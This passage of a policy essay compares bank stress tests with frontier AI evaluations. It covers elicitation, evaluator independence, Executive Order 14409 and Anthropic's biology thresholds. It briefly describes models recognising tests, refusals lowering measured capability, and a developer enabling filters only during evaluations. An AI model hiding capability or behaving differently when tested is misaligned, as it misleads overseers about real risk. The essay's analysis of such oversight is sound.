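Each set of bank models gives the lowest losses on the test for which the banks used it. If the banks had kept their 2014 models, their losses in the 2016 test would have been €237 billion, about a third more than the €179 billion they projected. The newer models were not more optimistic across the board, because on the 2014 test they give losses of €387 billion, far more than the older models do.

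The banks that would have had the largest losses in the new scenario under their old models tended to make the model changes that reduced their projected losses most, even after Niepmann and Stebunovs allowed for changes in how risky the banks' loans were. Keeping the old models would have added losses worth 1.7% of a bank's capital on average, but 15% for the ten banks that gained most from the changes. For the invented bank with $60 billion of capital, 15% would be $9 billion, or half of the fall in its capital ratio.

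Better modelling doesn't explain the changes well. When Niepmann and Stebunovs fed real economic data from 2013 to 2016 into both sets of copies, the 2016 set tracked actual losses only slightly better. Weaker banks' models tended to improve and stronger banks' models tended to get worse, perhaps because supervisors were watching the weaker banks more closely.

The study has weak points. Kok, Müller and Pancaro, citing an earlier critique by Covas, note that it ignores each bank's starting rate of default, which affects later losses. They also point out that the published figures already include supervisors' corrections. In addition, Niepmann and Stebunovs had to estimate what each bank's 2014 model would have projected under the 2016 scenario, and they used that estimate to measure the effects of both the new scenario and the new model. An error in the estimate shifts the two measured effects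 in opposite directions, which would produce some of the pattern even if every bank had been honest.

Kok and colleagues repeated the analysis with confidential ECB data on 85 banks and found the same pattern. It largely held in the banks' original submissions too, so the supervisors' corrections did not create it. Because they used the same method, their results cannot rule out the statistical problem, but the market's reaction makes pure error unlikely. In the two days after the 2016 results came out, share prices and the cost of insuring debt against default both rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced their losses most. The cost of insurance would have fallen if investors had thought the loans had become safer, so they seem to have expected lower capital requirements instead.

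Banks probably did skew their models in their own favour, though how much is uncertain. In *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), Niepmann and Stebunovs suggest that the American approach leaves much less room for this. They work at the Federal Reserve, which uses that approach. The finding that banks skewed their models is more credible because economists writing for the ECB, which helps run the European test, confirmed it.

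### Why the checks did not catch it

The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) examined the 2018 round and concluded that the banks' calculations were still partly a "black box" for the European Banking Authority (EBA). The EBA had the legal power to demand information from banks, require special reviews and join inspections, but it used none of these powers. It had about seven full-time staff for the whole exercise. It relied on each bank's supervisor to check the figures and gave the supervisors a non-binding manual, which suggested that they assess their own compliance with it. None of them sent the EBA an assessment.

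The supervisors did not examine the banks' models in depth on site either. They challenged a model only when its figures looked implausible. The EBA likewise checked the results for outliers, but the auditors pointed out that the most worrying banks may be those that should have been outliers and were not. Comparing banks reveals one that is more optimistic than its peers, but it misses an error that they all share. In a few cases, banks turned out to be short of capital soon after a test, in ordinary economic conditions, because the EBA had accepted their starting figures without checking them.

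The EBA's structure was also an obstacle, because national supervisors hold the votes on its board, and the European Court of Auditors warned that they may defend national interests. In the 2016 round the board let one large bank depart from the common method, to the bank's benefit, although EBA staff had raised concerns. No rule kept members with a possible conflict of interest from voting. Later that year a large majority of the board rejected a test run by supervisors. The auditors recommended adding one alongside the banks' calculations, and wanted the EBA to reject results that failed its checks. Some of the checking has since become more direct. The ECB visited banks during the 2025 test, according to *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*, a paper from FIS, which sells technology to banks.

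### Why let firms run tests at all

A bank knows things about its borrowers that no supervisor's template captures. Its own model can account for a loan book full of seasonal hotels or a contract that shifts losses to an insurer, while a supervisor's model usually works from coarser data. A bank that must project its own losses also has to hire people who can do it and keep its records in order, which helps in a real crisis. Separate models also offer protection, because if every bank relied on the Federal Reserve's models to manage its risks, a mistake in those models would affect every bank.

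Some evidence suggests that arguing with supervisors about the results makes banks safer. Kok, Müller and Pancaro compared 63 eurozone banks that took the 2016 test with 69 that did not. They measured risk as the ratio of risk-weighted credit exposures to total credit exposures. The tested banks reduced this ratio by about 4.2 percentage points relative to the untested ones. According to a World Bank blog post about the same line of research, the half of the banks that faced more scrutiny cut the ratio by 5.6 points more than the other half.

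These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The ECB tests large banks, so the untested ones were smaller, and the banks that supervisors questioned most closely may have been those with the most risk to shed. A later version of the study, *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2023), found no similar effect from higher capital charges or from publicity, which suggests that the scrutiny itself may explain the result. It also found that scrutiny worked only at banks that already had a strong culture of risk management.

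A test run by the firm itself is a good way to improve a firm that takes risk seriously, but a poor basis for a penalty. The American system roughly reflects this, since the Federal Reserve's test determines how much capital a bank must hold, while the bank's own test mostly shows how competent the bank is. This system needs a supervisor with enough staff to run its own test and assess the banks' tests. The EBA, with seven people, could not have done either properly.

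### When the firm hires the evaluator

A government that trusts neither the firms nor its own staff could rely on private evaluators. Finance has a long, troubled history with one kind, credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond.

Until around 1970, investors paid for credit ratings. The rating agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. This worked tolerably well for ordinary corporate bonds for decades. There were thousands of issuers, so no single client mattered much, and the agencies had a long record of defaults to learn from.

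The mortgage securities of the 2000s, by contrast, were new, and a small number of investment banks brought most of the deals. A bank could ask several agencies how they would rate a security and hire the most generous one, so an agency that was too strict risked losing the bank's future deals as well. Regulators added to the demand for ratings by writing them into the rules on what banks and other institutions could hold, which made a top rating valuable even to a buyer who doubted it. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its highest rating that year.

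Besides money, another cause was that the agencies' models understated the chance of house prices falling across the country at once. Honest analysts working for investors could have made the same mistake, but an agency analyst who suspected that the model understated the risk had little reason to press the point.

The market for AI evaluation looks more like mortgage securities than corporate bonds. It has only a few frontier developers, each important to any evaluator's income, and the product is too new to have much of a record. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they select. Government institutes also do evaluations, so "entirely" is too strong, but the description fits most other evaluations. The federation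 proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence.

Letting issuers choose their credit rating agency did at least as much harm as having them pay for the ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would have assigned an agency to each new structured security. The issuer would still have paid, but could no longer have chosen the agency. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it. Under the same arrangement for AI, developers would pay for testing while someone else picked the tester.

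### Access to AI models

For most frontier models, the developer does all three jobs. It decides which dangers to test for and sets the thresholds, runs the tasks, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer can get a low score for dangerous abilities just by putting less effort into elicitation, whereas a bank that wants a better result has to adjust its financial model. An outsider who reads the developer's score cannot easily tell how much effort went into elicitation.

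Niepmann and Stebunovs could catch the banks because every bank faced the same scenario and the EBA published the results in great detail. Neither is true of AI evaluations. A government could still get the same comparison by asking a developer to test both its old and new models with last year's method and with this year's. If the tasks have become harder, both models will score lower with the new method. If the new method lowers only the new model's score, the developer would need to explain why. The developer already has both models and both methods, so this would be cheap compared with most safety testing.

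The government and private companies have started to take over parts of the work from developers. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, introduced a platform that grades models on data nobody else has (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Private companies design some of the government's tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI built to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale may have a conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

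The GAO, which had earlier criticised how the Federal Reserve checked its models, has also tested AI models. It found that all four chatbots it tried, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The GAO answers to Congress and neither sells models nor promotes the industry, so it is a useful check on the other evaluators even if it tests only occasionally.

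What an outside evaluator can find depends on the access the developer provides. An evaluator with only the public version of a model sees roughly what an ordinary user sees. This is the right way to test the safeguards, but when the model refuses a request, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have answered. To measure that ability, the evaluator needs a version with the safeguards off, like the ones in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Reading the model's written reasoning can help the evaluator tell whether the model has recognised the test. An evaluator who is allowed to retrain the model can learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy. All of this work takes time, and an evaluator who has three days before a release will miss things that an attacker would find over three months.

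Testing agreements with governments are voluntary, so the developer can decide how much access to offer and what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may get less access next time, and so can feel the same pressure the rating agencies felt, even if the developer isn't paying. Bank supervisors are in a much stronger position because the law entitles them to the data. But the EBA had strong rights on paper and didn't use them, so a legal right to test models would achieve little without enough people who know how to use it.

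### Executive Order 14409

The largest change in who tests American models came on 2 June 2026, when the president signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 assigns the work to the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which handles electronic intelligence and protects military networks) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA). NIST has only a consulting role. The deadline was 1 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

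Section 3 has three parts:

- The agencies must develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
- They must design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
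- Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or approval before a developer releases a model.

The order contains no test for biological weapons or loss of control, so it covers only one of the three main dangers. It sets a time limit on the government's access to a model but no minimum depth, so either a full copy of the model or just a connection to the developer's servers would count. Because the threshold is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered.

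A developer that doesn't cooperate with the NSA can at least postpone its test until after release, when the result is least useful, because the agency cannot benchmark an unreleased model it doesn't have. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, since the agency must assess models whether or not their makers cooperate, but this is true only of models the agency can obtain. In late August a top official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026), though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The government has not published the framework.

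In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that without outside validation, nobody with the technical expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. Read strictly, the order has three departments develop the benchmark together and gives the director the final say on the threshold, so power is slightly less concentrated than Liu suggests. The objection still stands, because the NSA has the most cyber expertise of the agencies as well as the final say.

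The Federal Reserve has also designed, run and scored its own tests for years, but more outsiders can check its work. The GAO has audited it, banks can compare its projections with their own, and everyone can eventually see what the loans lost. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to seek public input on its scenarios and models every year. A classified benchmark has almost none of these checks. The Federal Reserve also has no use for the loan losses it tests for, while the NSA breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence and so has its own uses for a model that hacks well.

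Liu's remedy is to use federally funded research and development centres, non-profit organisations that work mainly for one government sponsor. Liu's examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. These centres already have secure facilities, cleared staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. They would assess the evaluations, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. Cloud companies in FedRAMP typically hire their own assessors, much as bond issuers hired rating agencies. Liu's version avoids this because the Defense Department would designate the centres, which take no money from developers.

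That makes the centres independent of the developers, but much less independent of the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department. A laboratory that depends on the department for contracts could tell the NSA that a benchmark contains an error, but would find it harder to say that the threshold is in the wrong place or that the agency wants a model for its own purposes. An assessor that reported to Congress, as the GAO does, would be better placed to raise those objections. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none and early access to a powerful model is valuable to a company.

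### Matching the jobs to the people

The people who design and score the test most need to be independent. The developer can run much of it, because it knows its model best and has the computing power, provided that someone else can repeat a sample of the work with the same access. An institute with a smaller team could then follow the ECB's "comply or explain" procedure. If its run of the sample produced a much higher score than the developer's, the developer would have to justify its own score or accept the institute's.

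| Job | Who could hold it | Skill | Access | Independence | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A government institute working with security and health agencies; a contractor under public review | Knowledge of real attacks; writing tasks that resemble them | Threat intelligence, some of it classified; little access to the model | From developers, and from any agency that wants the capability for itself | A model passes, then causes a harm that no task covered |
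| Run | The developer, with an institute or research centre repeating a sample | Elicitation; software engineering; laboratory work for some tests | The model with safeguards on and off, its written reasoning, computing power and several weeks | Less critical if others can repeat the work | A second team gets a much higher score from the same model on the same tasks |
| Score | The authority that must act on the result, with an outside auditor | Statistics; enough technical knowledge to challenge the developer | Complete records of every run, including abandoned ones | From the developer, and from whoever set the threshold | Scores cluster just below the threshold, or similar results get different verdicts |

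## Setting the severity and avoiding false assurance

An independent, competent evaluator can still pass a firm that is about to fail. Bank supervisors have done this several times, often because the crisis they imagined was too mild or of the wrong kind. But a scenario severe enough to rule out every failure would make banks hold more capital than the extra safety is worth. Academics also disagree about the best level of bank capital, with estimates ranging from 9% to 25%, according to Feldberg and Metrick (2021) in *Stress Tests and Policy*.

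### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The SCAP was the first stress test to set capital for American banks, but the United States had already tried the idea on two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They buy home loans from lenders or guarantee them, and by mid-2008 the mortgages they owned or guaranteed totaled $5.2 trillion. In 1992 Congress gave them a supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test.

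Congress also wrote much of the test. Each company had to hold enough capital to get through ten years of bad credit and interest-rate conditions, plus 30% for management and operational risk. For the credit losses, OFHEO had to find the worst losses over at least two years in a group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the US population. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and had house prices in the scenario follow those in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993.

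The rule took almost a decade to finish and came into force in 2002. That year three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters in which it applied. On 6 September 2008 the government judged both insolvent and took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

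In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Federal Reserve economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt OFHEO's model for the most common type of mortgage to find out what had gone wrong. They first gave the model the actual house prices and interest rates, so no error could come from the scenario. It still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The true figure was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

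OFHEO had estimated the model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending had changed a great deal. In the old data, a borrower who put down less than 10% of the price was about four times as likely to default as one who put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Re-estimating the same equations every quarter would have cut the forecast errors during the housing bust by about half, and adding credit scores and the quality of loan paperwork would have cut them further. Frame and colleagues suggest that OFHEO didn't update the model partly because the law required it to publish every scenario and parameter, so any real change meant a slow administrative procedure.

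The scenario was also too mild. It assumed house prices would fall 11% from their peak, but they actually fell 18%. It also assumed prices would rise for the first ten quarters, which is when new mortgages become more likely to default.

One of these two mistakes mattered more than the other. Under OFHEO's own model, the legal minimum of 45 cents of capital per $100 of guaranteed mortgages looked sufficient until June 2008. An up-to-date model with the extra variables would have shown a shortfall a year earlier. Adding the actual fall in house prices would have moved the warning to the end of 2006, but nobody had those prices then. Careful maintenance could therefore have brought the warning forward by about a year, and any earlier warning would have required someone to assume a worse crash than the one in the rule.

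Even that might have understated the danger, because the test counted only mortgages already on the companies' books, and the loans that contributed most to their failure dated from 2007 and 2008.

### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010 CEBS published results for 91 European banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland accepted an €85 billion rescue from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, largely because of its banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran a tougher test and told Allied Irish to raise €13.3 billion and Bank of Ireland €5.2 billion. Part of the difference came from a stricter standard, but the two banks together needed more than five times the shortfall the European test had found across all 91 banks. The European test also left out Anglo Irish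 Bank, which was state-owned by then and cost Irish taxpayers roughly €30 billion.

The EBA took over in 2011 with a pass mark of 5%. That July it found eight banks short by a total of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender, had 10.4% after the adverse scenario, more than double the pass mark. In October, Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and three governments offered to guarantee up to €90 billion of the remaining group's borrowing. Belgium and France added €5.5 billion of capital the following year.

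Both tests were lenient on government bonds, the main worry at the time. In 2010 banks had to assume losses on bonds they held for trading but not on those they meant to keep until repayment, which made up most of their holdings. The 2011 test required some provisions for those too, but it did not assume that any government would default. Six days after the EBA published the results, eurozone leaders agreed on a plan that imposed losses on private holders of Greek debt. In December the EBA recalculated banks' capital needs with government bonds at market prices and a 9% capital requirement, and found a shortfall of €114.7 billion.

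The officials left a government default out of the test because European governments had set up a rescue fund in May 2010 and were insisting that no eurozone country would default. An official test that assumed a default would have contradicted them and might have made investors sell.

Bonds were only part of the reason Dexia collapsed. It had also paid for long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and it failed when lenders stopped renewing the loans. The stress test measured capital, but a bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash.

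### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, with about $200 billion of assets, without ever having taken a Federal Reserve stress test. After the 2010 reforms, annual tests applied to banks with more than $50 billion of assets, a size the bank had reached by 2018. Congress raised the threshold that year, and the Federal Reserve then eased the rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in 2021, but a transition period meant its first test was not due until 2024.

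The bank had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds when interest rates were close to zero. The Federal Reserve began increasing rates in March 2022 and had raised them above 4.5% by the following February, which cut the market value of those bonds. By the end of 2022 the bank had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold until repayment, against total equity of about $16 billion. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day.

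A stress test probably would not have caught this. In the severe scenario for 2022, short-term rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell, as they usually do in a recession. Falling rates would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. The scenario published in February 2023, after a year of rising rates, again had rates falling. The capital rules also ignored losses on bonds held to maturity, much as the European test of 2010 had.

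The bank's own models showed a problem with its interest-rate risk, and its managers responded by changing the models. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, which Barr led, found that in April 2022 the bank changed its assumption about how long depositors would leave their money. This reduced the measured risk without changing the balance sheet.

### Banco Popular and the case for tolerating some failures

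Banco Popular, a Spanish bank weighed down by bad property loans, was one of 51 banks in the EBA's 2016 test, which had no pass mark. Popular's capital ratio fell to 6.6% in the adverse scenario, the fourth-lowest result. In June 2017 depositors withdrew their money faster than the bank could replace it. The ECB declared that it was failing, and Santander bought it overnight for one euro. Shareholders and the holders of its riskiest bonds lost their entire investment, but there were no losses for depositors or taxpayers.

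This is hard to call a failure of the test, because the result had placed Popular among the weakest banks in Europe, the investors who had agreed to bear its losses bore them, and its branches opened the next morning. Frame and colleagues similarly argue that an OFHEO scenario severe enough to ensure that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never failed might have cost more than it saved. The mild scenario therefore explains why they failed despite the test, but doesn't prove that the test was bad. This argument does not excuse OFHEO's neglect of its model, which they also criticize, because updating the model would have cost little.

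The defence depends on having a safe way to fail. Europe had built one by 2017, with an authority that could sell a failing bank overnight. AI has a partial equivalent when a developer runs a model on its own servers and can withdraw it. It has none for a model whose weights anyone can download, or for a pathogen that somebody has already made. An evaluator should therefore set severity according to whether the developer can reverse the harm, because it can tolerate a fair number of wrong passes if so and very few if not.

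### Sorting the causes

Most of these firms had more than one thing wrong with their tests.

| Firm | Wrong scenario | Weak model or accounting | Outside the test | Official reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | House prices fell too little and too late | Actual defaults were four to five times the forecast | Loans made after the test date | Unclear |
| Irish banks, 2010 | Too mild on loan losses | Banks' own loss estimates | Anglo Irish Bank | No government could default |
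| Dexia, 2011 | Lenders never withdrew | Small losses on bonds held to maturity | – | No government could default |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Rates fell | Assumption about deposits hid the risk | The whole bank, until 2024 | Supervisors were slow to force repairs |
| Banco Popular | Depositors never withdrew | – | – | – |

Reluctance is the hardest cause to prove, because some European officials may sincerely have thought that Greece would pay. But officials did have a reason to be reluctant. Feldberg and Metrick warn that publishing a particularly bad result as a crisis approaches could start a panic. The SCAP avoided this problem in 2009 because the Treasury was ready to cover any capital shortfall the test found.

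### Dangers that nobody tests for

An AI evaluator sets the severity largely by choosing which attacker to assume. The mild case is a student working alone with a chatbot, and the severe case is a well-funded team of specialists with months to work. Either choice leaves a gap if the evaluator tests for the wrong danger, as happened with interest rates in the American scenarios. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could score low on it and still pose a serious biological risk.

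Imagining new scenarios can fill only some of these gaps. Feldberg and Metrick ask whether a scenario with a crash in mortgage securities would have revealed the risks before 2008, and answer "Maybe". An easier precaution is to compare the list of tests with problems that are already under way. Interest rates had been rising for a year by February 2023, so including the rise in a scenario would have required no foresight.

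AI developers have had news of this kind. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released that September, attributes the change to disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. These evaluations are meant to measure hacking skill, but the worrying evidence was about the models' conduct, which a regime that recorded only scores would have missed.

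### Weak elicitation

OFHEO's model understated defaults because nobody kept it up to date. The closest equivalent in AI testing is weak elicitation, where the evaluator draws less capability out of the AI model than a determined user would. A loss model can overstate or understate losses, but weak elicitation always makes an AI model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

Refusals are the most obvious source of false assurance. Anthropic reports that they could lower the results of red-teaming, uplift trials and some automated biology tests of Mythos 5.1. The company therefore took several scores from an earlier version without the safety training, though even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Testing such a version is good practice, but some of the evidence therefore concerns a slightly different model from the one on sale.

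The tester's skill also matters. Anthropic had a group of its science fellows try to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, and they found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers. Across the red-teaming, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward, so a panel of weak testers would have underestimated what the model could do.

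The severity of a test also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard task once in 50 tries on average. An evaluator who runs it ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing a success, and will most likely record that the model can't do the task. An attacker who runs it 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. But repeated attempts help the attacker only if they can tell which one worked, which is easy when breaking into a server and hard when designing a virus. Testing with few attempts is therefore more misleading for cyber than for biology.

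Poor grading can also introduce errors. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, a model must design DNA fragments that would evade the checks run by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic, which plans to retire the test, says the scoring may reject some valid approaches and accept designs that would not work in a laboratory.

An evaluator who has under-elicited a model may not find out until somebody else does better. Evaluators can guard against this by paying a second team to try to beat the first team's score and publishing how much effort each team spent. If doubling the effort barely raises the score, the evaluator has some reason to think the score is near the model's limit.

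### Models that never leave the company

The definition of a release can keep AI models out of government evaluations, much as a size limit kept Silicon Valley Bank out of stress testing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which it described as noticeably better at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses it heavily for coding and agentic work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

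Model 2 has been tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers it, which is more than the law requires of most developers. But the American government's agreements focus on testing before release, so the testers may never examine a model that isn't released to customers. A model used only inside the company can still do damage, because it writes code and may have access to valuable systems. If release triggers outside scrutiny, developers also have a reason to keep their strongest models internal for longer. Feldberg and Metrick describe the same effect in finance, where tougher rules for banks push activity towards firms that supervisors watch less closely. The risk often returns to the banks through loans and guarantees.

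Safeguards can have gaps in coverage too. Anthropic relies on filters that block help with biological weapons, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they were not running on conversations with its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. An evaluator could have attacked the filters for weeks without discovering this, because the fault was in where they were switched on. Banks keep lists of their accounts that an auditor can check. An AI evaluator needs a similar list of every place where a powerful model is running and the safeguards that apply there.

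### An evaluator that cannot afford a bad result

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, and a bad enough result would have delayed a product. Outsiders cannot easily see how this affects its judgement. In a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign, the version without safety training scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but a developer has more reason to look for flaws in a test when the score is alarming than when it is comforting. Writing down beforehand what would make a result invalid would remove some of the developer's freedom to discount only the alarming scores.

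Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, had the power to order an outside review of the August report but did not. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it should order one next time.

Governments have their own reasons to prefer favorable test results. They want domestic developers to stay ahead of foreign ones, and their agencies increasingly use the models. European supervisors in 2011 were independent of the banks they tested but not of their own governments, and an AI institute inside a ministry could end up in the same position.

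Making less depend on the verdict can reduce the pressure. Anthropic has treated several models as having reached its lower biology threshold without being certain that they had. It also placed extra restrictions on biological research with Mythos 5.1, although it judged the model to be below the higher threshold. When safeguards are in place whatever the verdict, the evaluator has less to lose by admitting doubt.

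### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, each based on a different kind of attacker. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can do the work of the rare experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

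Anthropic has judged three models in this series to be below the CB-2 threshold within five months. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 called the judgement on that model much less clear than earlier ones. The company revised the threshold in August, and in September it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below it, with some uncertainty.

The September evidence was mixed. No expert rated the model's help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist. Of three chemists, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a score of zero. In another exercise, five teams of biologists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every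 measure. This result is close to what CB-2 describes, a model making up for missing expertise, but the task was harmless and only five teams took part.

The case for placing the model below the threshold therefore rested on what it did badly. It produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, observes that most of the finding depends on the model failing in these ways when people red-teamed it.

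Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable as the same model with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Participants worked on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths, and 27 of 32 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

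Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict and thinks it unlikely that such a modest improvement pushed the model over the threshold, but objects to the method. Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold, and each model looks like a small step from the last. Mowshowitz expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the remaining weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

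Arithmetic gives a good reason for the doubt. Suppose a project has five stages, all of which must succeed. With the model's help, a team has a 90% chance of success at each of four stages but only 10% at the fifth, which requires good judgement. Its overall chance is about 7%. If the next model, or a better way of using this one, raises the last stage to 90%, the overall chance becomes 59%. An evaluator who watched only the final outcome would have seen low scores for years and then a ninefold jump. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic describes roughly this kind of model, strong at most things and held back by one or two weaknesses. OFHEO's forecast errors followed a similar pattern, staying fairly small from 2002 to 2006 and growing dramatically once house prices began to fall.

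The remedy is to measure each stage separately. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the two thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. In the invented project, a rise from 10% to 30% at the weak stage would trigger a warning while the overall chance was still below 20%. This would not catch a weakness that disappears between one model and the next, but the evaluator would at least know which weakness the whole verdict depends on, and so where to focus elicitation most.

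### What a pass may certify

A pass can certify only that one version of a model, with specified tools and safeguards, stayed below a set threshold when particular testers spent a specified amount of effort trying to push it over. It cannot certify that the developer is safe, since the developer may be running stronger models that no outsider has tested. It also doesn't cover dangers missing from the test, or the same model after someone has retrained it or given it better tools. A pass is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

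Evaluators should word the result to fit those limits. They could defensibly report that teams given 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 produced no plan that graders rated above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Saying that the model "cannot help anyone to develop a new biological weapon" would claim far more than the evidence supports. The report would also name the scenarios and the experts, list the dangers left out, describe the problems that teams had with the software, and give the score that would have counted as a fail. Stiglitz and his co-authors could similarly have written in 2002 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would probably survive a regional housing slump like that of the 1980s, provided that borrowers still behaved as they had before 1997.

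## How firms manage to the test

Even a carefully worded pass can mislead if the firm did something special to get it. Large American banks have known since 2011 that another test was coming, and roughly what it would contain. They also have a lot of money at stake. For the invented bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point off the required buffer frees $5 billion for shareholders. Banks have found several ways to improve their results without becoming safer, and AI developers have found others, some of them much cheaper.

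### Hedges against the scenario

In the late 2010s some large American banks began buying "macro hedges", contracts that pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the Federal Reserve's scenario. Barr explains that these hedges were short-term and cheap, because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely.

Suppose the invented bank pays $50 million for three-month options that will pay $3 billion if share prices fall by 40%. In the test's scenario, prices halve at once, so the $3 billion offsets part of the bank's losses, and its capital ratio falls by 3.0 percentage points instead of 3.6. In a real recession, prices might fall by only 15% in the first three months, and the options would expire worthless. New ones would cost far more because a crash would look more likely, so the bank would probably have no hedge by the time prices had fallen 40%.

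Barr reports that the hedges cut projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks until supervisors dealt with the practice. He doesn't name the banks or give exact figures, and he was using the example to argue against showing banks the test in advance. But the tactic would work in any test that records a firm's protections on one day and treats them as still in place in a crisis. An AI developer could do the same by switching on an expensive filter only for the weeks of an evaluation.

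### Window dressing

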